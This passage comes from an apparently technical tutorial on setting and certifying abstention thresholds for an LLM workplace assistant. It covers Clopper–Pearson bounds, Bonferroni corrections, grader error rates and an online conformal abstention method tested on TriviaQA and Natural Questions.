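The last column counts the questions that have to arrive to yield enough accepted drafts. The company already has scores for its whole log, so an expert can skip the rejected drafts and mark only 59 accepted ones. At very low coverage, though, even a large log may not contain enough accepted drafts. In the tests by Terven and colleagues, the P(True) threshold for $t = 0.85$ accepted answers to only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. At that rate, it would take about 59,000 questions to collect 59 accepted answers.

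A perfect sample is also a lot to ask. A system with a true error rate of 2% would get 59 answers right in a row only 30% of the time. When the sample contains mistakes, the developers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate that would still give a 5% chance of so few mistakes. For the company's limit of 20%, it allows the following:

| Accepted answers marked | Most mistakes allowed | Chance of passing if the true risk is 10% | Chance of passing if the true risk is 15% |
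|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% | 10% |
| 50 | 5 | 62% | 22% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% | 35% |
| 200 | 30 | 99% | 55% |

With 14 labelled answers, a good system will usually fail the test. A hundred labelled answers are enough if the system's true risk is about half the limit. If the true risk is 15%, even 200 give it only a slightly better than even chance of passing.

### Choosing and certifying with the same labels

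The bound assumes the developers fixed the threshold before looking at the labels. Suppose they instead try ten thresholds on the same labels and keep one that passes. If the true risk at every threshold is just above 20%, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one passes would be about 40%. The real figure is lower, because the thresholds share many answers, but it can be well above 5%.

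One remedy is to split the labels at random, choose the threshold on one part, freeze it, and compute the bound on the other. The alternative is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each must pass at 99.5% confidence. If every answer is correct, this raises the number of answers needed from 14 to 24 for a 20% error limit, and from 59 to 104 for a 5% limit. Developers can then use every label both to choose the threshold and to compute the bound, but they have to list the thresholds in advance.

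Wagner used both remedies for the two-threshold policy, with the correction covering its two error limits. For Qwen2.5-3B, the policy answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, which gave an upper bound of 16%, above the 15% limit. Without that mistake, the bound would have been 10%, so a single labelled question decided whether the policy met this limit. Wagner also tried other pairs of limits, but warns that choosing a pair afterwards because it passed would void the guarantee.

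A very low bound from a sample with no errors can also be misleading. With one threshold, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the 77 false-premise CREPE questions in the certification data, which gave an upper bound of 3.8% on the share it would answer. On new test data it answered 7 of 91, or 7.7%. (These percentages are not selective risks.) The test result was still well within the 15% limit set in advance, and Wagner recommends quoting that limit. Repeating the procedure on 100 random splits per model produced a certificate for only 45 to 55 of them, but at most 3.8% of those certificates failed on the test data.

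### Checking a borrowed threshold

A borrowed threshold has one statistical advantage: the developers fixed it without any labels from the target, so they can certify it without a split or a correction. They can check it as follows:

1. Freeze the threshold, together with the model, the prompt and the method of scoring.
2. Draw a random sample of accepted drafts from the log and have someone who knows the subject mark them without seeing the scores.
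3. Draw and mark a smaller random sample of rejected drafts.
4. Keep, move or discard the threshold.

The samples have to be random. Sampling only answers that employees complained about would make the assistant look worse than it is, and sampling only answers that are quick to mark would probably make it look better.

Marking the accepted drafts gives the selective risk, and marking the rejected ones shows how many right answers the threshold withholds. If the model decides when to abstain, there may be no draft to mark. *I-CALM* therefore asks the model for its best guess after each abstention. The guesses show what share of likely mistakes the abstentions prevented, which distinguishes a model that abstains selectively from one that just abstains a lot.

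Suppose the borrowed threshold of 0.7 accepts 620 of the company's 1,000 drafts, and an expert marks 100 of the accepted drafts and 50 of the rejected ones. If 9 of the 100 accepted drafts are wrong, the upper bound on the risk is about 15%, which meets the limit. If 10 of the 50 rejected drafts are right, the assistant withholds about 76 right answers per 1,000 questions, though the range is roughly 38 to 128 because the sample is small. The developers would probably keep this threshold.

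With 100 accepted drafts, the number of mistakes leads to these decisions:

| Mistakes among 100 accepted drafts | What it shows at 95% confidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | The risk is below 20% | Keep the threshold, or lower it if many rejected drafts are right |
| 14 to 27 | The risk could be above or below 20% | Mark more drafts |
| 28 or more | The risk is above 20% | Raise the threshold or discard it |

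A threshold can meet the limit and still reject too many right answers. If only 3 of the 100 accepted drafts are wrong, but 35 of the 50 rejected drafts are right, answering every question would give an estimated error rate of about 13%. The company would be withholding around 266 right answers that it could show while still meeting the limit.

If there are too many mistakes, the developers should look at how the wrong answers scored. If they mostly scored just above 0.7, a higher cutoff will remove them. If they scored as high as the right answers, no cutoff will help, and the company needs a different score. The developers need a fresh sample to certify any new cutoff they pick from these marks. Marking more drafts after an unclear result also counts as a second try, so they should plan for it in advance, for instance by allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each stage.

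### Cheaper labels

A program or another language model can mark thousands of answers at little cost, but its mistakes affect the threshold. In Moon's audit, the main model grader agreed with 97.1% of the checked labels and string matching with 83.8%. On 60 replies where the two disagreed, the model grader matched the checked labels 86.7% of the time and string matching 10%. Some of the string matcher's mistakes involved abstentions, because it looked for phrases such as "not sure" only in the first sentence.

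Exact matching tends to be too harsh. Terven and colleagues reviewed a sample that included 62 answers exact matching had marked wrong, and 40 of them were right. They chose the sample to include enough of each kind of response, so 40 out of 62 isn't the error rate for the whole dataset. Language models can be poor graders too. In an earlier phase of the same project, a model running locally agreed with the expected marks on only 44 of 56 difficult test cases, so they didn't use it.

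The agreement rate alone doesn't tell a developer which way the error rate will be off. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that a grader marks wrong, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it marks right. If the true risk is $r$, the grader reports

$$w = r(1-b) + (1-r)a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{w-a}{1-a-b}.$$

Suppose the true risk is 12%, and a harsh grader marks 10% of right answers wrong but catches every mistake. The measured risk is then 20.8%, and the developers reject a good threshold. Now suppose the true risk is 25%, and a lenient grader accepts 30% of wrong answers but never rejects a right one. The measured risk is then 17.5%, and the developers keep a bad threshold. Both graders judge about 92% of answers correctly.

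Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires an expert to mark a random sample of the same answers. A few grading mistakes can matter when two methods perform similarly. In Moon's comparison of the external threshold with the "I abstain" line, changing the grades of two or three replies out of 500 per checkpoint would have erased the difference at $t = 0.75$ and $0.9$.

These graders also had an answer key, which the company lacks. A model could check the drafts against the company's documents instead, but it would accept any outdated answer that matches a document, such as last year's hotel allowance.

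### Learning from feedback after launch

Once the assistant is in use, employees could rate its answers with a thumbs up or down, and the system could keep adjusting its threshold based on those ratings. Lee, Jung and Park (2025) developed a method for this in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. Unlike methods with a fixed calibration set, it doesn't assume that questions keep coming from the same distribution.

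The system gives a weight to each of 1,000 candidate thresholds. For every question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights, and shows the draft if its score is at least that high. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $\lambda$, and an abstention costs $1 + \lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error limit and $\lambda$ is the square root of the planned number of questions. With a limit of 10% and 30,000 questions, a wrong answer costs about 173 and an abstention about 18. The system then updates the weight of each threshold $\tau$:

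$$\text{new weight}(\tau) = \text{old weight}(\tau) \times e^{-\eta\,\hat{\ell}(\tau)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\hat{\ell}(\tau)$ is the estimated cost of using $\tau$ on this question. The estimate divides the cost by roughly the chance of observing it, so costs that the system rarely observes count for more when they do appear.

One rating gives information about many thresholds. Suppose a draft scores 0.8, the system draws a threshold of 0.6, and the employee gives the answer a thumbs down. The system would have shown the same wrong answer at any threshold up to 0.8, so it lowers the weight of all those thresholds.

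If the system draws 0.9 instead, it abstains, and nobody finds out whether the draft was right. Every threshold above 0.8 would also have made it abstain, so those thresholds all lose a little weight. After many abstentions, the system becomes more likely to draw a lower threshold and show an answer. Employees will therefore see some wrong answers while the system is learning which threshold to use.

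Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 on 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a 20% limit on the error rate. The error rate was 28.2% without abstention and 18.1% with their method. A simpler version, which updated only the threshold it had drawn, reached 24.6%. A version that was told whether each draft was right, including the drafts it withheld, reached 16.6%.

They also switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions partway through 60,000 questions, with a 10% limit. GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.2% when Natural Questions made up a fifth of the total and 11.1% when it made up four fifths. Across these and similar mixtures, the error rate was about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions. The guarantee covers all the questions together, so the company could stay within its limit overall while the assistant gave far too many wrong answers about supplier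 contracts.

A different problem arose when the system started with Natural Questions and then moved to TriviaQA. GPT-5.4 gave practically the highest possible score to 44.5% of its answers to Natural Questions, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold could separate these wrong answers from the correct ones, so in long runs with a 10% error limit the system learned to abstain on nearly every question before it reached TriviaQA.

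The formal guarantee also needs far more questions than the company has. With 30,000 questions, 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the formula allows mistakes beyond the limit equal to about 7% of all questions. If the system answers 60% of the questions, its selective risk could reach 22% even though the limit is 10%. With 1,000 questions, which is a month's worth for the company, the allowed excess is about 41% of all questions, so the guarantee is useless.

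In these experiments, a language model with an answer key rated every answer shown. When Lee and colleagues reversed 20% of the ratings at random, the error rate on Natural Questions rose from 18.1% to 22.9%. Employees will be even less dependable. Someone who asks about the hotel allowance doesn't know the answer, and may give a thumbs up to a fluent but wrong one weeks before the finance department rejects the claim. An expert who marked a small random sample every month would catch some of these mistakes. If the sample included withheld drafts, the expert would also find correct answers that employees never saw.
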